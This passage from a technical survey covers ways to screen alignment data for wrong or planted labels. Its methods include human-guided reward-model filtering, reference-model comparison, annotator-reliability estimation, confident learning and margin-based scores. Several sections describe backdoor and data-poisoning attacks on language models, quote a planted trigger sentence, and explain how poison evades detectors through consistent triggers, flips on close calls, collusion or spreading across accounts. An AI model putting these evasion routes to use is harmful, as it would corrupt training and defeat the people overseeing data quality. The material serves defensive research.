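The first stage covered about 1 million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model wrote a short guideline on what a good answer should contain. Annotators corrected the guidelines and decided which answer was better. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a model run the code for programming questions, but they couldn't let a model decide for them. Skywork calls the resulting labels gold data.

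In each round, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold data. They then searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. If the model gave the human label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.9$. Several LLM judges labelled the retrieved pairs. The prompts showed the answers in random order and included similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team ran each judge several times and combined the verdicts.

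The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The team trained a separate gold reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label matched the preference of the gold reward model and also that of either the best reward model from the first stage or the LLM judges. To save money, they ran the judges only when the best reward model's preference differed from the label.

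To test the filter, people judged random samples of the pairs it kept and the pairs whose labels it flipped. The table shows how often they agreed with the resulting label. The baselines are two reward models from Skywork's previous generation.

| Models used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Baseline, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
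| Both baselines | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two baselines was no better than using the larger one alone, which is what we would expect if both make the same mistakes. Most of the improvement came from the gold reward model. The paper gives no sample size, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. If the people who did this check followed the same guidelines as the gold annotators, that partly explains the agreement.

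These figures allow a rough estimate of recall. If they held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, the filter would have caught about 12.9 million wrong labels and missed about 3.6 million, a recall of 78 percent. It would also have discarded about 1.1 million correctly labelled pairs, a false positive rate of 5 percent. The implied error rate in the original data is 41 percent, which is high, but the figure includes every near-tie on which people happened to prefer the other answer.

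Skywork also ran the first stage without human guidance, using only LLM judges and the best reward model. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the filtered data averaged 74.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 79.0 with human guidance and 72.2 with no filtering. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance but only to 74.5 without it, which suggests that many of the unguided flips were wrong.

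Human checks helped more when annotators had more information and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the guidelines and other notes on each pair, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other tools as well. Careful labels are expensive, though. Skywork's example budget allows 50 cents for a human label and 1 cent for checking a pair in the second stage.

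### Comparing answers with a reference model

An instruction pair has only one answer, so there is no preference order to check. A screener can instead have a reference model answer the same prompt and measure how much the two answers differ. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison as the first stage of a detector called RFTC.

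Their attacks add a fixed sentence to the answer whenever the prompt contains a trigger. One poisoned translation reads "For Citi, at least, this is a mathematical game. Get out of my way!" Comparing whole answers could miss a short insertion in a long text, so RFTC splits the suspect answer $y$ into sentences $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and scores each against the reference answer $\hat y$:

$$\text{conf}(x,y) = \min_{j} P_2(y_j, \hat y).$$

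Here $P_2$ is the percentage of two-word sequences in the sentence that also occur in the reference answer. Any competent translation will share some sequences with the sentence about Citi but probably none with "Get out of my way!", so the minimum is close to zero. RFTC treats an example as suspicious if its score is below 10.

On a Chinese-English translation dataset, the first stage flagged 97.6 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples and 11 to 15 percent of the clean ones. If 1 percent of the data is poisoned, only about 6 percent of the flagged examples are poisoned, so this stage is useful mainly for reducing the number of examples left to check.

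The second stage groups the suspicious answers by their wording. It represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the other answers, and sorts the answers into up to ten clusters. Poisoned answers that repeat a sentence form tight clusters, while clean answers are more scattered, so RFTC accepts the most scattered cluster as clean and removes the rest. In the main tests, on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, the two stages together caught 95.9 to 99.8 percent of the poisoned examples, with a reported false positive rate of 0.0 percent. Models trained on the remaining data never produced the planted sentences in the tests, while models trained on the unfiltered data produced them for 80 to 99 percent of triggered prompts.

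The false positive rate was higher on data with no poison. RFTC removed 4.7 percent of one clean translation dataset and 9.4 percent of the clean question-answering data, but almost nothing from the other translation dataset. This happens because RFTC keeps only one cluster and removes any others, whether or not they contain poison. A screener who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned should expect these losses.

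Recall also fell to 65 percent in one test, which used 10,000 translations and the lowest rate of planted sentences. The attack used three different sentences, and RFTC most likely caught two and missed the third entirely, which would leave one complete backdoor in the data.

The reference model can be much smaller than the model being trained. For translation, Chen and colleagues used a reference model with 78 million parameters to protect a model with 7 billion. A reference model with 2 million parameters flagged 30 percent of clean examples in the first stage, but one with 610 million was hardly better than the 78-million one. Detection also barely changed when the researchers planted a backdoor in the reference models that produced a different harmful sentence from the dataset's. Detection would fail if the reference model had learned the same backdoor as the dataset, because the two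 answers would then match.

RFTC depends on good answers resembling one another. Good translations and short factual answers often do, but two good replies to a request for advice may share very few two-word sequences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of open-ended answers is still an unsolved problem.

The reference can also be the model about to be fine-tuned, provided it hasn't yet seen the data. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) has this model answer each question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism. A checker then compares both answers with the label and treats the label as suspect if they are inconsistent. For suspect examples, the model writes new answers using similar trusted examples, and RobustFT keeps the half in which the model is most confident.

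Luo and colleagues tested RobustFT on Llama-3.1-8B with 30 percent of the training labels corrupted. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 65.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Fine-tuning on the corrupted data lowered the score to 59.5 percent, while using RobustFT raised it to 68.2 percent. Without the checker, RobustFT scored 65.3 percent, so detection contributed most of the gain over the original model. Letting the model select the examples itself didn't help, as it scored 59.1 percent.

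They report accuracy after training but no detection rate. We can estimate one roughly for MMLU, which has four options per question. Suppose the checker requires the label to match the model's direct answer, and the model is right on 65 percent of the training questions. The checker would then flag at least 35 percent of the correct labels. It would miss a random wrong label only if the model chose the same wrong option, which happens about 12 percent of the time. Recall would therefore be at least 88 percent. With 30 percent of labels wrong, about half of the flagged labels would be correct. These correct labels would mostly be answers the model doesn't yet know, so deleting them would remove much of what fine-tuning could teach it.

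### Estimating each contributor's reliability

When several people label the same examples, their agreement shows how reliable each of them is, even if nobody knows the right answers. The standard method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, gives each annotator $j$ a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$. The entry $C^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ is the chance that the annotator gives label $\ell$ when the true label is $k$. For preference pairs, the labels are "first answer better" and "second answer better".

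*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that the method alternates. The first uses the current matrices to estimate the probability of each true label, given the labels $z_{ij}$ that the annotators chose:

$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,z_{ij}},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the overall share of label $k$. The second step re-estimates the matrices, counting each example in proportion to these probabilities:

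$$C^{(j)}_{k\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{ij}=\ell} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}.$$

The steps repeat until the numbers barely change. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) proves that a version of this procedure converges and accurately estimates the annotators' abilities.

Suppose three annotators label the same 1,000 preference pairs. A and B are honest and right 90 percent of the time. C is malicious and reverses most labels, so C is right only 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the expected counts are as follows.

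| Pattern of labels | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 170 |
| A and B agree against C | 650 |
| A and C agree against B | 90 |
| B and C agree against A | 90 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on both labels, and it starts by taking the majority label as true. A and B each match the majority on 910 pairs and C on 350, so their estimated accuracies start at 91, 91 and 35 percent. When A and C outvote B, A and B cancel out because they are equally reliable. That leaves C's label, which has only a 35 percent chance of being right, so the method favours B's label. Repeating the calculation with updated probabilities lowers C's estimated accuracy to 23 percent, then 21, until it settles at 20, with A and B at 90.

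The final estimates give the right label on 95.4 percent of pairs, compared with 84.6 percent for a majority vote and 90 percent for A or B alone. C's labels are useful because C is consistently wrong. The estimate also gives the screener reason to distrust everything else C contributed, including pairs that nobody else labelled.

The same counts would fit equally well if A and B were right 10 percent of the time and C 80 percent. Starting from the majority vote rules out this alternative only if most annotators are honest. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested how well such methods handle dishonest annotators by adding up to 40 adversaries to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian methods stayed accurate until adversaries made up about 35 percent of the pool, though their results varied more from run to run. A weighted majority vote did worse than a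 simple one once adversaries reached about 30 percent.

Trusted labels are a safer starting point. They are essential when there are only two annotators, because a single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to set the initial matrices for two LLM annotators.

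Collusion is more dangerous than a single malicious annotator. Suppose two colluders submit identical labels that are wrong on 20 percent of pairs, and the third annotator is honest and 90 percent accurate. Because the colluders always agree, the method rates them as perfect and the honest annotator as 74 percent accurate. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) warns of this kind of attack. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) offers a partial remedy. Its algorithm sorts annotators into honest and adversarial groups, merges the adversarial group's labels into a single set, and combines that set with the honest annotators' labels. If the sorting finds all the colluders, they count as one annotator, even if there are ten of them.

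Reliability scores can also fail to reveal a careful attacker. A contributor who is normally right 90 percent of the time but flips their labels on the 5 percent of pairs that mention a chosen target is still right 86 percent of the time overall. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at least 3 points, so this contributor is hard to distinguish from an honest one. Finding the attack would require a separate score for pairs about the target, but the screener doesn't know what the target is.

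The method also assumes that annotators err independently, but the LLM judges Kohli tested did not. It assumes, too, that every item belongs to one of a few classes. *AGORA* (2026) points out that if quality is continuous, the estimates converge to the closest class model and not to the truth, so more data won't remove the error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) handles near-ties by adding a "tie" class and dropping the pairs that the model assigns to it. It argues that this avoids unfairly penalizing annotators who get many ambiguous pairs. This is only partly true, because the confusion matrix has no term for how hard a pair is. The GLAD extension adds one, making the chance of a correct label $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i})$ for an annotator with ability $\alpha_j$ and an item with ease $\beta_i$.

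Removing unreliable annotators may also change what the dataset measures. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The paper notes that people interpret identical questions differently, so some of the excluded annotators may have understood the question differently from the others.

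### When sources answer different questions

Two reliable sources can disagree about a pair because they define "better" differently. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, needed pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and found that two popular datasets did not always provide them. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen answer is the safer of the two, but it may still be unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer is often just less helpful. In one example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" while the rejected one declines to give the address.

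Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify every answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. It classified 82.2 percent of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2 percent of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. Their figures don't support their conclusion that the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are "effectively inverted". Combining these percentages with the number of pairs that passed their filter gives the full breakdown.

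| Verdict on the two answers | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the pairs in the last row have labels that contradict the safety verdicts. Where both answers are safe or both are unsafe, the verdicts can't show which one should be preferred. These pairs may be unsuitable for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and Kumar and colleagues had good reason to leave them out, but that doesn't make them mislabelled. A screener who treated every unsafe chosen answer as an error would flag more than four-fifths of PKU-SafeRLHF.

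The breakdown depends on GPT-4o-mini's labels, which matched human labels on 93 percent of 200 answers in a separate check. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labelled an answer safe when people considered it unsafe, so the breakdown probably undercounts unsafe answers somewhat.

Using one dataset to check another can fail. Skywork trained a reward model on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and tested it on general human preferences. The model agreed with people on only 41.9 percent of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. A screener that used this model to check ordinary chat data would dispute most of the correct labels.

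Other disagreements arise because the two answers are about equally good. In most HelpSteer pairs, for example, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used gave both answers similar scores. Some of the code pairs contained functionally identical programs, with extra commentary in the chosen answer.

Djuhera and colleagues also found that filtering by agreement and quality can distort the mix of tasks. They kept pairs with good prompts if the reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one and reasonably high overall. Requests for information then made up 28.5 percent of the data, compared with 48.6 percent in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Models trained on the filtered data were slightly worse than those trained on TuluDPO at following instructions and writing code. They then added 20,000 pairs chosen by task, relaxing the prompt-quality rule for some,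 and models trained on the expanded data did better than the TuluDPO models at both.

To find out why two sources disagree, a screener needs to know how each label was produced. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labelling system that records this. A language model answers ten fixed questions about a prompt and a response, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the model's answers into a verdict. For example, refusing a request for instructions on a sensitive topic counts as a justified refusal. A fixed ranking of the verdicts, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance, then determines the preferred response. Anyone who disputes a label can see whether the disagreement is over the model's answers, a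 rule or the ranking.

The audit covered 481 newly generated pairs. When the language model read the prompt again with each answer, it described the same prompt differently for the two answers in 291 pairs. Lyu and Rahmani then had it describe each prompt once and used that description for both answers. The label reversed in 65 of the 465 pairs that still received one. They also asked the same model to judge the answers directly, without the recorded questions. In the 443 pairs where it had a preference, it disagreed with the new label 93 times. Using a different language model to describe the prompts reversed 40 or 46 of the 465 labels, depending on the model.

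Lyu and Rahmani stress that none of these figures is an error rate, because they don't know which labels are right. The figures show how much a label can depend on how the labeller reads the prompt. The choice of labels also affects the trained model. Models trained on the 443 pairs with the recorded labels refused 5.1 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than those trained with the direct judge's labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts.

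A recorded answer can still be wrong. On 200 prompts that six people had also labelled, the language model disagreed with the human majority in 43 of 182 cases about whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43, the model labelled the prompt as a request for them and the majority did not. The model also failed to give usable answers for eight prompts, all of them harmful and about self-harm, because it offered support or declined instead of filling in the form. A screener who drops such failures would leave some of the most sensitive pairs unchecked.

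## Flagging pairs that a trial model finds hard to fit

A screener with no trusted second source can still test each label against the rest of the dataset. The usual method is to train a trial model, which takes little compute and is used only to score the data, and look for examples it fits badly. Accidental errors are mostly unrelated to each other, so the model learns the pattern in the correct labels first. A wrong label then produces a high loss or, in a preference pair, a negative margin.

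### Scoring before the model memorizes

Flipped labels become harder to detect if the trial model keeps training on the examples it has to score. Suppose each pair's margin $m$ is the sum of a shared part, which the model learns from all the other pairs, and a private part, which it learns only from that pair. Suppose also that once the model has learned the shared part, a correctly labelled pair has a margin of 2 and a flipped one a margin of −2. Further training raises each private part at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.12 for the correct pair and 0.88 for the flipped one. When the flipped pair's margin reaches 0, the correct pair's has reached 2.3. By the time the flipped pair's margin reaches 2, the correct pair's is 2.9, and a search for negative margins misses the flipped pair.

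Cross-validation keeps a model from scoring pairs it has memorised. The screener splits the data into folds and scores each fold with a model trained on the others. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) uses six reference models in three pairs, and averages each example's DPO loss over the three models that did not train on it. Scoring each pair during the first pass through the data, just before the model trains on it, takes less compute because it needs only one training run, but the earliest scores come from a model that has learned very little.

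### Confident learning

The standard version of this idea comes from classification. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from held-out predictions $\hat p(j\mid x)$, the probability that a model gives to class $j$ for example $x$. They then compute a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives to that class on examples that carry its label:

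$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$. An example labelled $i$ counts as a likely member of class $j$ if $\hat p(j\mid x) \ge t_j$. If several classes pass, the most probable one wins. The method tabulates the given labels against these likely true labels, and every example off the diagonal is a suspected error. On the image collection ImageNet, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile".

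The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. They also make the method cautious. For preference pairs whose answers are in random order, the classes would be "first answer better" and "second answer better". If the model gives the recorded labels an average probability of 0.7, the method flags a pair only when the opposite label gets at least 0.7, whereas a simple disagreement rule would flag it at 0.5 or above.

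Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the example. Preference data violates this assumption, because errors concentrate on pairs that are close in quality. Natural errors are also harder to find than random ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested confident learning on 40,000 scanned pages. A review had already found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of these pages. Confident learning estimated the error rate at 2 to 6 percent, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page on which the model disagreed with the label found 24 to 38 percent of the wrong labels, at a precision of 38 to 53 percent. The models had trained on a different part of the same collection, so they had probably learned some of its recurring labelling mistakes.

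Confident learning works directly on instruction pairs whose answers come from a fixed list, such as "Positive" and "Negative". For open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent is the average loss per token, but a good answer in unusual wording can also have a high loss. Preference pairs partly avoid this problem because they compare two answers to the same prompt.

### Three scores for a preference pair

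The first score is the reward gap. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averages the difference between the two scores:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[r_j(x,y^+) - r_j(x,y^-)\big].$$

An average score below zero across the ten models suggests a wrong label, and one near zero suggests a weak preference. The standard deviation measures how much the models disagree about a pair. Some averages were negative even though the models had trained on the pairs they scored, but any wrong labels they had memorized would have passed as correct.

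DPO has no separate reward model, so the margin $m$ in its loss replaces the reward gap. This margin is $\beta$ times the difference between how much training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability and how much it has raised the rejected answer's.

The third score uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token. In 2024, Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, proposed a method called PerpCorrect, which scores a pair by

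$$\text{PPLDiff} = \log \text{PPL}([x;y^+]) - \log \text{PPL}([x;y^-]),$$

where $[x;y]$ is the prompt followed by the answer. A high value means that the model finds the chosen answer less natural than the rejected one, so the label is suspect. One passage of the paper states the rule the other way round, which anyone implementing it should watch for.

The pair about Lucifer and the morning star can illustrate the scores with invented numbers. Suppose the prompt has 10 tokens with a total log-probability of −30. Preference training raises the log-probability of the answer about Venus (40 tokens) from −90 to −80 and lowers that of the answer calling Lucifer a planet (20 tokens) from −40 to −45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin of the correctly labelled pair is $0.1 \times (10 + 5) = 1.5$.

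| Score | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO margin | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of the recorded preference | 82% | 18% |
| DPO loss | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| PPLDiff before preference training | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| PPLDiff after preference training | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Before preference training, PPLDiff is close to zero and slightly favours the wrong answer. Kong and colleagues found the same problem across a whole dataset, where an untrained model's scores for correct and flipped pairs overlapped completely. The DPO margin subtracts the reference model's preferences, so it starts at exactly zero and reflects only what the model learned from the pairs.

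PerpCorrect therefore begins by training a surrogate model on about 50 trusted pairs, whose labels are known to be correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores of the noisy data, one for correct pairs and one for flipped pairs, and places the cut-off where they cross. It then adds the most clearly correct pairs to the training set, along with the most clearly flipped ones after reversing their labels, and repeats the process. With 40 percent of labels flipped, a model trained on the corrected data reached 81 percent reward accuracy when PerpCorrect had 10 trusted pairs and 95 percent when it had 50.

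Those results were measured after training, and the paper's main experiments don't report recall. They also rely heavily on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which better answers replaced the original chosen ones. This leaves a wide gap between the two answers, which should make flips easy to spot. On the more varied OASST1 dataset, a different model trained after correction reached only 68 to 71 percent.

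### From a margin to a confidence

A negative margin is stronger evidence against a label from a careless annotator than against one from a careful annotator. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the two kinds of evidence. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's probability for the recorded preference and $\eta$ is the annotator's reliability, the probability that the label is correct is

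$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log\frac{w}{1-w} = m + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

After each round, an annotator's reliability becomes the average $w$ of their labels, and the model trains on the reweighted data. This is close to the Dawid-Skene method, with the trial model as the second annotator. If the dataset doesn't record who labelled what, all the labels share one reliability.

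The assumed reliability, $\eta$, sets the margin below which $w$ falls under one half. With $\eta = 0.9$, the second term is 2.2, so this cut-off is −2.2. The flipped Lucifer pair, at −1.5, would still get a confidence of 67 percent.

One pair that RE-PO flagged asks the model to classify a description of a South Korean film with only a number from 1 to 14. Both answers begin with the correct number, 13. The rejected answer then adds a short explanation, while the chosen answer invents a long series of further problems and gets several of them wrong. RE-PO's confidence in this label was about 0.037, and a person would probably also doubt it.

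That confidence depends on the model's own preferences, however. When $w$ is low, training pushes the model towards the opposite preference, which makes the margin more negative and lowers $w$ again. A model that starts with bad preferences could therefore come to reject good labels, a risk that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In a test with artificial noise, their estimates of annotator reliability closely followed the true values. This shows that the method can estimate how many labels are wrong, which is easier than identifying them.

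### Measured detection rates

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, report how well the margin picks out individual flips. They subtract a running average $\mu$ from each margin and divide by a running standard deviation $s$, giving $z = (m-\mu)/s$. Each pair then gets three weights that sum to 1:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}.$$

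The constants $\pi$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how sharply the weights respond to $z$. The weights determine whether training follows, reverses or softens each label. The calculation reuses numbers that DPO already computes, so it adds no measurable training time.

With 20 percent of labels flipped, $q_{\text{flip}}$ separated flipped pairs from the rest with an AUC of 0.731. It averaged 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of the unflipped pairs would catch about 22 percent of the flipped ones, and roughly half of all flagged pairs would be flips.

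The true performance may be better, because some of the original labels were already wrong. An independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 percent of the labels in a held-out sample of the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the original labels are wrong. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so a perfect detector of wrong labels would flag a fraction $1-e$ of the flipped pairs and $e$ of the unflipped pairs, for an AUC of $1-e$. If all 22.9 percent were real errors, the highest possible AUC would be 0.77. Some of the disagreements are surely near-ties or mistakes by the reward model, so the real maximum is higher.

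The result also depends on which labels are wrong. In another test, Cho and colleagues flipped what they call hard pairs. The AUC was 0.29 with 5 percent flipped, 0.49 with 20 percent and 0.59 with 30 percent. At 5 percent, the method tended to score the flipped pairs as cleaner than the rest, and it classified 26 percent of all pairs as most likely flipped. These errors arise partly because subtracting the average makes $z$ negative for any pair with a below-average margin, even if the model's ranking matches the label.

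Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found no useful signal when they recomputed PLC-DPO's weights on finished models. With 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels flipped, flipped pairs received 10, 20 and 30 percent of the total correction, respectively, as they would if the method had spread it at random. Memorization is a likely reason, because their models had trained on every pair twice, while Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights over a single pass.

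### Why close calls stay hidden

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread but doesn't subtract the average. On the first pass, it flags a pair if the result is below a negative cut-off (−0.85 in their language-model runs). They tested it on simulated data and on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with random flips in UltraFeedback. In the simulated data, the model has the right mathematical form and flips occur only on pairs whose true margin exceeds a minimum.

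| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, true margin at least 1.5 | 70% | 1.2% | 83% |
| Simulation, at least 2.5 | 87% | 1.1% | 87% |
| Simulation, at least 3.5 | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Simulation, at least 4.5 | 98% | 0.5% | 94% |
| Language model, 10% flipped | 31% | 10.8% | 24% |
| Language model, 20% flipped | 31% | 11.4% | 40% |
| Language model, 30% flipped | 30% | 12.9% | 50% |

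The simulated flips become easy to find as the preferences become clearer. On the language model, RW-DPO missed more than two-thirds of the flips, even though it flagged more than a tenth of the other pairs. Those figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.69 under the same normal assumption, close to the PLC-DPO result. Existing errors in UltraFeedback affect this test too. Precision was 17–42 percent after one pass through the data and 24–50 percent after two. One pass may therefore leave a trial model undertrained, but the one-pass runs also used a looser cut-off, which could explain part of the difference.

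Some flips would be undetectable even with a perfect model. Let $d$ be the true margin between two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest judge prefers the better answer with probability $\sigma(|d|)$ and the other with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$. If someone flips the label afterwards, these probabilities change places. A label that contradicts the true preference could therefore be a flip or an honest minority opinion, and the first is

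$$\frac{\sigma(|d|)}{\sigma(-|d|)} = e^{|d|}$$

times as likely to produce it as the second. When flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. At $d = 0$ that is one half, because both explanations predict a coin toss.

Flips are usually a minority, which makes a contradicting label even less likely to be a flip. If a fraction $\rho$ of labels are flipped, the odds that it is a flip are $\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,e^{|d|}$. The table gives the resulting probabilities for a screener who knows every true margin.

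| True margin | Honest judges who agree | Flip probability if 20% are flipped | If 0.5% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 3.6% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 89% | 14% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97% | 43% |

When 20 percent of labels are flipped, a contradicting label is more likely to be an honest judgment than a flip unless at least 80 percent of judges would agree on the pair. When an attacker has flipped 0.5 percent, the required agreement is 99.5 percent. Finding every flip without a mistake is harder still, and Luo and colleagues prove that it requires margins of order $\log n$ for $n$ pairs, or about 11 for 50,000 pairs.

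This limit applies when each pair has a single label. Asking more people about the same pair shows how close the call is and whether the recorded label disagrees with the others. In this model, undetected flips on close calls do limited damage to the ranking of answers, because the clear-cut pairs determine which qualities count as better. The flips mainly distort how strong the preferences appear to be. But an attacker can exploit the difficulty of detecting these flips, which is why Fu and colleagues chose to swap answers of similar quality.

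### Difficult examples and consistent poison

A high loss can also mean that an example is difficult. The model may not know the fact that makes one answer better, or the topic may be rare in the data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* discards the half of the data with the highest held-out loss, on the grounds that difficult examples harm training whether or not their labels are right. Cao and colleagues point out that difficulty and correctness are separate. A screener who wants to remove errors without losing rare knowledge should treat a high loss as a reason to check the label. The spread across several trial models may help decide which pairs to check first. A wrong label is more likely when all ten models give a clearly negative gap than when the gaps scatter around zero.

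Flagging hard-to-fit pairs also misses consistent poison, because the trial model learns it easily. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) trained image classifiers on data containing nine kinds of backdoor. In every case, the average loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. *Setting the Trap* (2023) found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, an older language model, with a backdoor in 5 percent of a sentiment dataset. Classifiers that read only the model's first four layers had fitted the examples with a trigger word after about 500 training steps, well before they fitted the main task.

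Flagging pairs with unusually low losses instead can also fail. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* notes that some poisoned examples keep a high loss and that, after enough training, many clean examples have a low one. Answers that look ordinary, such as the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' attack, might not have an unusually high or low loss.

Flipped preference pairs that share a feature can teach the trial model the wrong preference in the same way. Luo and colleagues simulated annotators whose errors depended on a feature unrelated to quality. When the features were skewed, the flips shifted the learned preference towards that feature, and with 40 percent of labels flipped, no method recovered the true direction. A model that has learned the wrong preference gives flipped pairs positive margins and correctly labelled pairs negative margins, so removing the worst-fitting pairs would strengthen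 the attack.

Splitting the data at random puts poison in every fold, so it can help to split by contributor instead. A model trained without one contributor's examples can't learn that contributor's trigger or bias, so any clear-cut pairs the contributor flipped should again have negative margins. This requires a record of who supplied each example, and it fails if the attacker has spread the poison over several accounts.

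## Looking for unusual words, embeddings and gradients

A trial model learns consistent poison easily, so a poor fit won't reveal it. Anomaly detection looks for the consistency itself, assuming that planted examples share something that clean ones lack. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) assumes that the trigger adds a common feature to a model's internal representations, making poisoned examples more similar to one another than to clean examples of the same class. Most detectors treat the planted examples as outliers, as the conference talk *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out.

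The assumption can fail because planted examples may have little in common on the surface, or because clean examples can also form groups. Two hundred harmless questions about Welsh grammar are as similar in vocabulary, style and subject as many sets of backdoor examples. Anomaly detection can find such a group, but a person has to decide whether it is malicious.

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. Counting words needs no model, and a perplexity filter needs only a small one. Embedding methods run every example through a larger model, often after training it on the suspect data. Gradient methods add a backward pass, but the two main ones skip that training and can finish sooner.

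### Counting words

If a trigger always comes with the same output, it will be more common in examples with that output than in the rest. For a word $w$ and an output $y$, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, measure this with a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR}(w; y) = \log \frac{\hat P(w \mid y)}{\hat P(w \mid \text{not } y)}.$$

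Here $\hat P(w\mid y)$ is the share of words in examples with output $y$ that are $w$, excluding very common words such as "and". A small constant prevents division by zero.

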